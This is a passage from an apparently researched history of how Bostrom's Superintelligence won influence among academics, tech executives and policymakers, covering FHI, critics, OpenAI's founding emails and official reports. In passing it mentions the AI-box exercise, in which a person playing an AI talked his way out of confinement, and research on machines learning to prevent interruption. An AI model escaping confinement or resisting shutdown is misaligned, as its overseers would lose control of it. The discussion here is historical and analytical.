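The network is easier to trace than the signal, because conferences have programmes and lists of speakers. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk, and according to Sandberg attendees received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. This favours the earlier of the two dates for the start of the book, since Bostrom must have been well into it by the end of 2010. In December 2012 Oxford hosted a conference on artificial general intelligence, and FHI ran another alongside it on the technology's likely effects. In September 2013 Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, gave the keynote address at another Oxford conference, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett also attended.

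Between these events, a study group at FHI discussed Bostrom's drafts and wrote its own papers on the questions they raised. The institute also hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, to work on technical AI safety. An independent writer could hardly have arranged all this. By the time the book came out, influential people had already heard its argument, and some had been able to suggest corrections.

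But Hassabis and Russell may have gone to the conference because they were already interested, so their attendance doesn't show that it persuaded them. People outside universities could also reach wealthy technologists. Hassabis had spoken in 2010 at a summit that Yudkowsky's institute organised in San Francisco, and on that trip he met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who sometimes visited FHI, first became worried about AI by reading Yudkowsky online. Oxford probably made more difference to academics, who could spend two days at a philosophy conference there without having to justify the trip.

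Sandberg writes that FHI also preferred to contact the public, policymakers and entrepreneurs directly instead of publishing only for other academics. The Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift had created, encouraged this. Its director, Ian Goldin, wanted each institute to be able to explain how its research could bring about change, and the school supported work with governments abroad.

Several of the most impressive connections came after publication. In January 2015, Musk pledged ten million dollars for AI safety research. FHI helped evaluate the applications, and Musk became one of its donors. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations that October. These events can't explain why Musk and others admired the book in 2014, though they may be why Bostrom's influence lasted.

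### Studies of the AI safety community

Sociologists and other researchers have since studied the community that grew up around these ideas. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions.

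They argue that the community's social life and its research support each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group where people read *Superintelligence*, moves on to online forums, and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. As people like this spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, the community keeps a voice in public debate even when outsiders criticise its ideas.

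In this story, the student reads the book because friends in a club recommend it, and Oxford plays no part in that choice. If real members often joined this way, the network that mattered had grown much larger than Bostrom's own and no longer depended on his university.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* has clear limits as evidence about 2014, though, because it is mainly about a community that had already formed. One turning point it describes is the money that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022, eight years after the book. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine neighbouring groups in depth, such as researchers working on AI's present harms. Most academic fields have career advice, prizes and places to argue, so without a comparison it is hard to know which of these practices made this field unusually influential.

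*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, comes closer to measuring a network. It maps collaborations on a selected set of AI safety publications and finds that individual researchers with mixed credentials link universities to companies. FHI employed such researchers. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time there and later helped develop the standard method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. But a map of collaborations cannot show who persuaded whom, and the choice of publications affects which links appear.

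Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia, where they escaped its burdens but may have lost some of its strengths. They would have had good reason to keep their academic standing if it had remained essential, so a university post probably helped most when the subject was still embarrassing and became less useful once companies and donors were willing to pay for the research.

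### The charge of laundering

Critics argue that academic form and rich supporters gave transhumanist ideas an authority they had not earned. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made the best-known version of this case in an April 2024 paper. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they asked how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal and what motivates people to build it.

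"TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these share members, values and an ancestry in early twentieth-century eugenics, and that wealthy people in the technology industry gave them money and influence. Part of this ancestry is easy to document, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In an earlier Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepted that Microsoft and Google wanted profits but thought that ideology was just as important to the race to build AGI.

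Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label explains anything. One difficulty is that it covers both people who want to stop AI development and people who want to speed it up. Torres sees this as a quarrel within one worldview, and the two sides do share many hopes and a lot of vocabulary. But a shared worldview can't by itself explain why only some readers found Bostrom's warning convincing.

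James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, says in "The Politics Of Superintelligence" (*Noema*, December 2025) that Bostrom gave "academic respectability" to scenarios from science fiction and obscure blogs. In his view, the book's sorting of possibilities into types "made even wild speculation appear scientific", and in this way Bostrom "laundered existential risk into respectable discourse". He points out that the book contains no technical AI research. He also says that such ideas spread because a rich movement gave them "money and access to power", and that they distract governments from harms such as automated surveillance of warehouse workers.

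O'Sullivan is right that classification can make a guess look like a finding, but "laundered" is too strong, because laundering hides a source and Bostrom named Yudkowsky, Vinge and Good. He did leave out much of the transhumanist setting, so a reader could finish the first chapter without learning what kind of people had kept the subject alive. But O'Sullivan himself says that Bostrom organised incoherent fears into "a rigorous framework", which is more than relabelling them.

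His history is also imprecise in places. He says that the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses came from the circle around Yudkowsky in the 1980s and 1990s, but Yudkowsky was a child for most of that time, and Bostrom named both theses in 2012. Funding explains the later history better than it explains the book's initial success, because Martin's grant was enough for a few researchers, and much of the largest funding from effective altruists arrived after 2014.

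These critics are not entirely independent of one another. Gebru and Torres's paper and the study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in the same special issue, First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024). Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors argued that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seemed to limit what computer scientists could publish. Because both papers were chosen for one critical collection, their agreement is weaker confirmation than similar views reached separately would be, though that does not make them wrong.

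A defender of Bostrom can reply that the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Suppose a reader who cannot judge the argument gives it a 10 per cent chance of being sound, and believes that Oxford University Press is four times as likely to publish a sound manuscript as an unsound one. The imprint should raise the reader's odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a chance of about 31 per cent. If the reader then learns that the press could not tell good arguments from bad ones on this subject, the chance should return to 10 per cent but fall no further, because unearned prestige is not evidence against the argument.

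This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the book because of the Extropians. It is a weaker answer to O'Sullivan, who is mostly explaining why the idea spread, since a true idea can spread for bad reasons. Bostrom's defenders can say that Oxford's philosophers had no control over who found the book persuasive. Ough's account supports them, since the faculty seems to have had little interest in promoting FHI. But Bostrom and his staff did promote the book from an Oxford address, so the university's name helped promote it whether or not the philosophers approved.

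### After the institute closed

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, two days after the special issue appeared. Their relationship had been failing for years. In late 2020 the university stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds. FHI's staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into their account. Ough also describes faults on FHI's side. A former senior colleague thought that FHI had been badly hurt by being uncooperative, and another resigned in 2021, writing in a letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

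In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for an email he had sent to the Extropian list in 1996, in which he used a racial slur and said he thought black people were less intelligent than white people. Torres had found the email, and critics took it as support for the link with eugenics. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, Oxford later said it closed FHI because it lacked administrative capacity, and denied that the email was a factor. Oxford's public statement recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field".

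There is little sign that the book's reputation suffered after April 2024, which suggests that it did not depend on a continuing connection with Oxford. That July, Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), which was sceptical about AI catastrophe, gave the book more credit than any other book for moving AI safety from "silly" to "serious". In 2025, O'Sullivan called Bostrom a "former Oxford philosopher" but still treated the book as the most influential statement of its tradition.

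*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) credits Bostrom's publications of 2011 and 2014 with first setting out alignment as an agenda separate from making AI more capable. The credit is misplaced, because Yudkowsky had done this in 2001. The error suggests that academic publication still affects whom other academics cite, long after the author has left his university. Navaie works at Lancaster University and had no obvious reason to favour Oxford.

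This is a weak test, however. Every copy of the book still has the press's name on it, and the copies already sold still list Bostrom's old titles, so readers could still see the Oxford connection. Bostrom had also had ten years to become famous in his own right. By the time FHI closed, ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, which could have kept interest in the book high even if his standing had fallen. Three writers who chose to discuss *Superintelligence* also can't represent everyone who might have stopped reading it.

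Bostrom's next major book, *Deep Utopia*, came out from a small American publisher a few weeks before the closure and seems to have had much less influence. The book is about what people would do with their lives if superintelligence turned out well, and much of it consists of lectures and conversations between fictional characters, so it would probably have found a different audience even if Oxford had published it.

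## What technologists and executives said and did

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates all praised *Superintelligence* within nine months of its publication. Their praise was brief, and all three had other reasons to be interested in AI, so any assessment of the book's influence on them has to consider what they already believed and what they did next.

### Elon Musk's posts

Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, called the book "worth reading" on Twitter on 3 August 2014, a month after it came out in Britain. He wrote in the same post that "we need to be super careful with AI" and that it was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). In a second post that day he hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought this "increasingly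 probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.

Musk did not explain in either post what he liked about the book, and he mentioned neither Oxford nor any particular argument. ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) reported that he wrote after reading it, about a month before its American release. He presumably had a British, electronic or advance copy.

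Musk was already worried about AI when *Superintelligence* came out. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk*, he had invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco company that wanted to build a single system with human-level vision, language and movement. He had also invested in DeepMind. In June 2014, before the book went on sale, he told CNBC that he had made these investments to keep an eye on AI, which he saw as potentially dangerous, rather than to earn a return. The book may have given him better reasons for this fear and a good occasion to announce it.

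Besides *Superintelligence*, Musk recommended *Our Final Invention*, by the documentary maker James Barrat, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* By then he was calling for governments to regulate AI, and his tone was less sober than Bostrom's. He said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible.

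### Sam Altman's two blog posts

Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and advises new companies. In February 2015 he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a bracketed aside, he recommended Bostrom's "excellent book" as "the best thing I've seen on this topic". His is the only one of the three endorsements that compares the book with other work. It fits the view that the book succeeded as a synthesis, since Altman ranked it above whatever else he had read but did not call its ideas new.

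Altman also argued the case himself, and several steps in his argument match Bostrom's. He wrote that a machine need not hate people to kill them, just as people wash their hands without any ill will towards bacteria. He also argued that most goals could make use of resources that people need, that survival is a useful subgoal for many goals, and that progress might look slow and then "go vertical".

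Other parts of the post rely on the kind of curve-fitting that Bostrom had warned about and set aside. Altman described progress in machine intelligence as "a double exponential function" and asked readers to consider how far computers had come in the 40 years from the video game Pong to virtual reality. He also suggested that intelligent machines might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of alien life.

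In the second post, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman called for government regulation. He wanted governments to watch for groups getting close to superhuman machines and to require companies to demonstrate their systems' abilities periodically. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection and approve each step of a machine's self-improvement. He was not optimistic that this would stop anything worse than an accident, and cited the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments", the exercise in which Yudkowsky had talked his way out of confinement.

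Altman also proposed giving the first superhuman machine a rule against harming humanity, which he compared to one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Bostrom had used Asimov's laws to illustrate how hard it is to write safe rules for a machine. Altman conceded that nobody knew how to implement his rule, but he still started from an approach that the book treats as unpromising.

The same post counts against one version of the argument from tone. Altman's list of the possible benefits of superhuman machines included a way for people to upload themselves and "live forever in computers". Bostrom had kept this sort of hope out of his opening chapter, but Altman was happy to publish it under his own name, so he can't have needed protection from it.

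Altman had many sources besides Bostrom's book. He had studied in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He thanked seven people for reading his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and "especially" Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. In a note, Altman wrote that neural networks had done better than he expected at captioning photographs and playing video games, and that he was surprised how unimpressed most people were. His account is first-hand evidence for the effect of timing, and he gave these advances more space than he gave the book.

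### Bill Gates's recommendations

Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said on Reddit in January 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence and agreed with Musk. On 29 March, Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, interviewed both men at the Boao Forum, a conference in China for business and political leaders. According to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge"*, a notice from the Cambridge centre that Rees co-founded, Gates said that he saw the risk the same way as Musk and would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book.

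On the same day, China Daily (2015) confirmed that Gates had named the book, but its garbled English report credits Musk with some remarks about putting intelligence into silicon.

33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) attributes those remarks to Gates and reports them more fully. He said evolution has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm, but it runs on "an extremely slow computer" with little memory and no way to send data except by talking. He said that a machine running that algorithm in silicon would be superhuman almost immediately. It could then read everything on the internet, so people had "essentially been building the content base for the superintelligence".

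Gates's idea is close to one in Bostrom's fourth chapter, where a machine leaps past human level once a single missing insight is found, and then reads the Library of Congress. This similarity is the best sign that any of the three men took a specific argument from the book, though the argument concerns the speed of a takeoff more than the control problem. But Gates could have found the idea elsewhere. Altman had written a month earlier that intelligence might depend on a single algorithm, and he credited the idea to brain researchers and his undergraduate adviser.

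Gates recommended the book again on 1 June 2016, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read*. He paired it with *The Master Algorithm*, in which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos describes the search for one algorithm that could learn everything. Melinda Gates said to the same audience that she could tell what was on her husband's mind from his bag of books, and that "there have been a lot of AI books".

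Bill Gates's account of the danger changed. In March 2016, as Hutt (2016) reported in *Bill Gates on Reddit*, he again sided with Musk, but now he worried that a few people might control an extremely intelligent system. This differs from Bostrom's control problem, which would arise no matter who owned the machine.

In *The Age of AI has begun*, Gates (2023) named three books that had "shaped my own thinking on this subject": *Superintelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Jeff Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains*. He added that he did not agree with everything in them. This is the most influence any of the three men attributed to Bostrom's book, but Gates wrote it eight years after Boao and did not explain how the book had shaped his thinking.

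Gates said more about why he liked a later book. In December 2024, Slashdot's *Bill Gates Recommends Four Books That 'Make Sense of the World'* quoted him recommending *The Coming Wave*, by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, "more than any other on AI". He praised its clear view of both opportunities and risks, and Suleyman's first-hand experience of the industry. Bostrom had no such experience and wrote mostly about the risks, so Gates must have valued *Superintelligence* for something else.

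### Google, DeepMind and Peter Thiel

Bostrom gave a talk at Google in 2014. In 2015 Edge, a website that organises conversations among scientists and technologists, listed him at its "Billionaires' Dinner" with Salar Kamangar, a former chief executive of YouTube. He clearly had access to senior people at Google, but an invitation to speak is not evidence that they read the book, let alone that they changed any plans because of it.

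DeepMind's founders knew the book's argument long before 2014. Hassabis had spoken at the 2011 conference where the early manuscript circulated, and his co-founder Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, six months before the book came out, the founders reportedly asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. If Bostrom influenced them, he did it through drafts and conversation.

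Peter Thiel was also interested in the subject before *Superintelligence* was published. He gave money to Yudkowsky's institute in the 2000s and then invested in DeepMind.

### Musk's ten million dollars

In January 2015 Musk pledged ten million dollars to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new charity co-founded by Tegmark, for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Galef (2015) reported in April that the programme had received nearly 300 applications and reviewers had invited about a quarter of the applicants to continue. According to Tegmark (2015) in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, Gates called the programme "absolutely fantastic" at Boao.

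The pledge came five months after Musk recommended the book, but the book may not have prompted it. Musk already feared AI and had invested in AI companies before then. The pledge also came within days of the Puerto Rico meeting, where he could discuss the subject with researchers in person. FLI had started in spring 2014, before the book was published, and would probably have approached him anyway.

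The case for an indirect effect is stronger. A donor worried about AI needs projects to fund, and Bostrom had set out to divide the control problem into parts that people could study. If his book helped researchers write proposals, it may have made Musk's money easier to spend, whether or not it persuaded him to give it.

### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Musk later sued the company, and much of the founders' correspondence became public through the case. The first email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is from 25 May 2015, when Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan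 Project for AI".

A month later he suggested five people to govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Three of the five had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in the previous year. They were also rich, famous and useful to a new laboratory, which is enough to explain why he chose them.

Nobody mentions Bostrom or his book in the collection's emails from May 2015 to September 2016. This is only weak evidence that the book was unimportant, because Musk and OpenAI released emails that bore on their dispute about money and control. OpenAI published its own selection to argue that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. People who have all read a book also have little need to cite it to one another.

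Some of Musk's language may reflect Bostrom's influence. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), The Verge's list of the trial exhibits, includes a November 2015 email in which Musk called AI potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat" and wrote that "action should follow belief". His draft of OpenAI's announcement promised to benefit "humanity as a whole" and spoke of "the future desired by the sum of humanity". The first phrase resembles what most charities promise. The second sounds a little like coherent extrapolated volition, but Altman's next draft dropped it.

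OpenAI's founders mainly feared something like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, with a person in charge. Musk wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind", to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which he feared Hassabis might create. They worried that Musk might end up with the same power himself.

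Their remedy is harder to reconcile with the book. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which Musk, comparing many AIs with a small number, said, "We think probably many is good." Brockman later explained that many agents of similar ability could restrain a bad one. That might work in a slow takeoff, but by Bostrom's reasoning, the leader in a fast takeoff would pull ahead before the others could respond.

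Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with Yudkowsky's readers, criticised OpenAI's plan to publish its research, and in January 2016 somebody sent Musk the post. Sutskever summarised the objection for his colleagues: if a "hard takeoff" occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup."

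In this case, an argument about takeoff did affect the founders' plans. But they encountered it through a blog, and "hard takeoff" was the usual phrase in the online discussions around Yudkowsky, while Bostrom wrote of a "fast" takeoff. The book may have made them more receptive to the argument, but nothing in the emails suggests it did.

Bostrom's readers could also have found reasons in the book not to start OpenAI, since he warned that rival projects might neglect safety in order to win. At Boao, Musk had said that people should put "vastly more effort into AI safety" than into advancing AI. Yet according to KTVU's *Live updates*, he put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, nearly four times his pledge for safety research. Musk could reply that OpenAI was a safety measure. In Altman's first plan, safety was "a first-class requirement", and Musk told Nvidia's head in 2016 that the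 goal was safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

The 2026 trial did not settle what had motivated OpenAI's founders, and neither side had to prove what anyone had read in 2014. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* describes a cross-examination about whether Musk had considered starting an ordinary company instead of a non-profit. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared vision, while OpenAI's lawyers denied that anyone had promised to keep it a non-profit forever. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

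Musk has given another explanation in interviews. In 2023 he traced OpenAI to arguments with his friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who he said had called him a "speciesist" for putting people before machines. If so, those arguments mattered more to OpenAI's founding than any book. But he told this story years later, when he had fallen out with OpenAI and had an interest in how people remembered its origins.

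### From endorsement to influence

The book probably gained more from Musk than he did from it. Within two days, several news organisations had reported his post, usually with the comparison to nuclear weapons in the headline. When the Future of Humanity Institute quoted the post in its advertisement, it cut the sentence about "nukes" and kept the one about being careful.

The endorsements were not independent of one another either. Gates repeatedly said he agreed with Musk, and he recommended the book while sitting beside him. Altman wrote his warning three months before he proposed a joint laboratory to Musk, whose views on AI were already well known. Altman may have been sincere, but he had something to gain by agreeing with Musk.

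People who already fear AI are more likely to read a book about its dangers, so we can't tell from a list of endorsements whether the book changed anyone's mind. Suppose 20 of 100 executives are worried about AI, ten of them read the book, and eight of those recommend it. Of the 80 who are not worried, four read it, and it persuades two of them to recommend it. The book has changed the minds of half the unworried executives who read it, but eight of its ten endorsements come from people who already agreed with it.

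Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who later led the UK government's taskforce on advanced AI, finished the book on a flight to the United States and wrote down what struck him in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*. He introduced Bostrom as an Oxford professor and admired the breadth of his knowledge, which he said covered philosophy, computational neuroscience and physics. The first thing that stood out for him was the surveys giving a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2040, though he added, with a smiley, that the experts were "plausibly at the optimistic end of the spectrum". Musk, Altman and Gates did not mention Oxford or the surveys when they recommended the book.

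## What official documents show about policymakers

Hogarth seems to be one of the few people who have both held a senior government post in AI and published notes on *Superintelligence*. He took up the post in June 2023, nine years after the book came out, so the book was probably one of several influences on him. For most other policymakers, the best evidence is in official documents, but it is easy to read too much into them. A parliament can invite an author without agreeing with him, and a committee can cite a book to support something it already meant to recommend. A policy that officials justified with the book's argument would be much better evidence.

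### The White House report and Obama's interview

The Obama administration held workshops on AI in 2016 and published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that October. The report describes an intelligence explosion much as Good had, including the possibility that people would lose control of the machines and die out. It links the recent attention to this fear with statements by industry leaders, a description that fits Musk and Gates better than Bostrom. The report says long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears are justified. It recommends dealing with existing safety and security problems and funding some research on the longer term.

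Credit for the research seems to belong elsewhere, although an admirer of Bostrom could count it as a success because he had asked for research more than for regulation. Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had good reason to notice any debt to this literature. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) singles out a discussion of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a technical paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two American universities, and a citation of a paper on famous AI predictions. The second paper's lead author was Stuart Armstrong of FHI, so the White House did cite work from Bostrom's institute, but that work was about how badly people forecast AI.

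According to MIRI, Barack Obama answered questions about AI risk and *Superintelligence* in an interview with *Wired* in autumn 2016. He said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away". He had told his national security team to worry less about machines taking over than about people using AI to break into computer systems. He thought it prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence, but he mentioned Musk rather than Bostrom as someone worried about superintelligent machines. Obama evidently knew the argument, though he may not have read the book, and he did not think the argument called for a change of policy.

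### The House of Commons inquiry

In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. It received 67 written submissions, questioned 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind, where members met Hassabis. Its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), was published that October. The report's 212 footnotes cite newspaper stories and blog posts as well as academic papers, but none cites *Superintelligence*, and the committee never mentions Bostrom.

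The parliamentary committee dealt with general AI in part of one paragraph. It noted a continuing debate about when such a machine might arrive and whether it was possible at all, then quoted a warning from "Professor Stephen Hawking and others" that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake ever". Hawking's co-authors were Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. Khatchadourian lists Hawking among the physicists who "echoed" Bostrom's warning, but the committee's footnote dates their article to June 2014, the month before *Superintelligence* came out. Russell had spoken at an Oxford conference in 2013, so he could have heard the argument from Bostrom's circle without the book.

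Bostrom's colleagues feature more prominently than his book in the records of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, gave evidence on 24 May, and the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) also lists a joint written submission from FHI, the Cambridge centre, FLI and a smaller Oxford group. The committee's report quoted Cotton-Barratt on medical privacy and on how little anyone understood about why AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had beaten a human champion. He told members that Britain was "world-leading" in research on such questions and had the "intellectual leadership", citing FHI as one example. The committee repeated both phrases in its conclusions.

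FHI and its partners also proposed a commission like the one on the ethics of IVF that Baroness Warnock led in the early 1980s. The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which would set out principles and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit the technology's "progression". This is the closest the inquiry came to adopting an idea from Bostrom's institute, but the innovation charity Nesta had already proposed a similar commission, and members' reasons for theirs were mostly concerns about bias, privacy and unexplained decisions. They also thought it too soon to regulate the whole field. A select committee can only make recommendations, so even full agreement with FHI would not have made its proposal government policy.

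The committee's report did cover one part of the control problem, under the heading "Verification and validation". It described work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to prevent the interruptions. Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence explains why a machine might try to prevent them. Armstrong was the Oxford researcher behind this work, but the committee took its account from the BBC and mentioned neither FHI nor superintelligence.

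The committee also used evidence from outside Oxford. It took its working description of AI from *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Karran, 2016), a submission from the transhumanist think tank Transpolitica. The passage describes "statistical tools and algorithms" that specialise in a single area or task, and nothing in it suggests a transhumanist source. The Oxford Martin School (2016), to which FHI belonged, was similarly restrained when it announced that its researchers had contributed evidence, naming transparency, bias and accountability as the issues that most needed attention.

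### Bostrom before the House of Lords

Bostrom was one of the first three witnesses when a House of Lords committee on AI began its hearings on 10 October 2017. The chairman opened by asking for the biggest opportunities and risks "over the coming decade", which left little room for the book's subject. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Bostrom first mentioned basic research and better search engines, then self-driving cars, the surveillance of Chinese citizens and autonomous weapons. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist sitting beside him, remarked that most of his examples were "pretty negative". When asked about AI's limits, Bostrom said that it still had very little common sense or true understanding of language, and that it was an "open question" how far the next decade would change this.

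The third witness was Michael Wooldridge, the head of Oxford's computer science department. He called general AI "the big dream" of the field, meaning conscious machines that could hold conversations like the one in the room, and said there had been no substantial progress towards it.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence preferred Wooldridge's account. *AI in the UK* (2018), its report, states that there had been "little to no progress" on artificial general intelligence and cites his written evidence. In the summary, members said they had discussed "superintelligent machines which far surpass our own cognitive abilities", but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". So the Lords considered the book's central claim, with its author available to question, and set it aside. Bostrom and Wooldridge were both Oxford professors,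 so the university's name can't have decided between them. Wooldridge's 25 years of AI research probably counted for more.

At least one committee member, the sociologist Lord Giddens, was largely unpersuaded by Bostrom. He attended the first hearing, and at a later one told witnesses that human and machine intelligence were separated by a gulf that "cannot be breached". The committee did use FHI's work on more immediate dangers. It cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report that listed FHI first among several institutions, to support a warning about fraudulent emails that imitate a friend's writing.

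The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, cited Bostrom in arguing that it was short-sighted to deny the real opportunities and risks of human-level machines. Its criticism looks better now than it did in April 2018, because less than five years later the public was holding long conversations with ChatGPT, though with little reason to think it conscious. Bostrom's "open question" was a more accurate answer than the committee's dismissal, but members could not act on it.

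### Other official invitations

Khatchadourian does not say which presidential commission Bostrom addressed in Washington, or what he talked about. It may have been the bioethics commission, the best-known one at the time. If so, the topic may not have been AI, because that commission was studying neuroscience and the enhancement of human abilities, and Bostrom had written about enhancement for years.

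Georgia's diplomatic mission and a UN research institute on crime organised the October 2015 United Nations meeting on AI, where Bostrom and Tegmark both spoke. Diplomats who attended would have heard the argument from Bostrom himself, but a meeting of this sort does not commit any government to anything.

An earlier British document may have brought FHI's ideas closer to ministers. In late 2014, within months of the book's publication, the government's chief scientific adviser published an annual report on innovation and risk, accompanied by essays from outside experts. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord of FHI wrote one on existential risk from new technologies. Ministers did not have to agree with it. The adviser's office presumably chose Beckstead and Ord for their own expertise.

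### Official texts that take the risk seriously

The European Parliament came close to adopting Bostrom's warning in 2016. That May its legal affairs committee circulated draft recommendations on robotics, in which it warned that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades and endanger "the survival of the species". The committee gave no source for this warning. By the time the full Parliament passed the resolution in February 2017, members had cut the passage to a remark that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

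The British government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 went well beyond the Lords report of three years earlier. It said that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and that such concerns were not confined to the fringes of the field. The strategy came out before ChatGPT, so the new chatbots can't explain the change. But "non-aligned" is not Bostrom's term. He wrote mainly of the control problem and of "loading" values into a machine, while "alignment" spread through the work of Russell, MIRI and the AI laboratories.

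In 2023 officials began to speak much more openly about extinction, usually citing scientists and companies. In late May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google, signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Gates. Fisher and Severini describe how António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said within two weeks that the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers who designed it" and proposed steps towards the global governance of AI. That October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of a small risk that people could lose control of "super intelligence", and quoted the same statement in support, attributing it to leading AI experts.

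An exchange in the United States Senate shows how an idea could pass from the book's readers to politicians but lose most of its meaning. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman the warning about humanity's survival from the 2015 blog post that recommended Bostrom's book. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

Later official work has relied even more on computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, chaired the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which some 30 governments supported. The report discusses loss of control at length. Bengio also helped lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July. Companies that sign the code agree to assess their most powerful models for loss of control and other serious risks. This commitment is probably the closest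 that any policy now in force comes to Bostrom's control problem.

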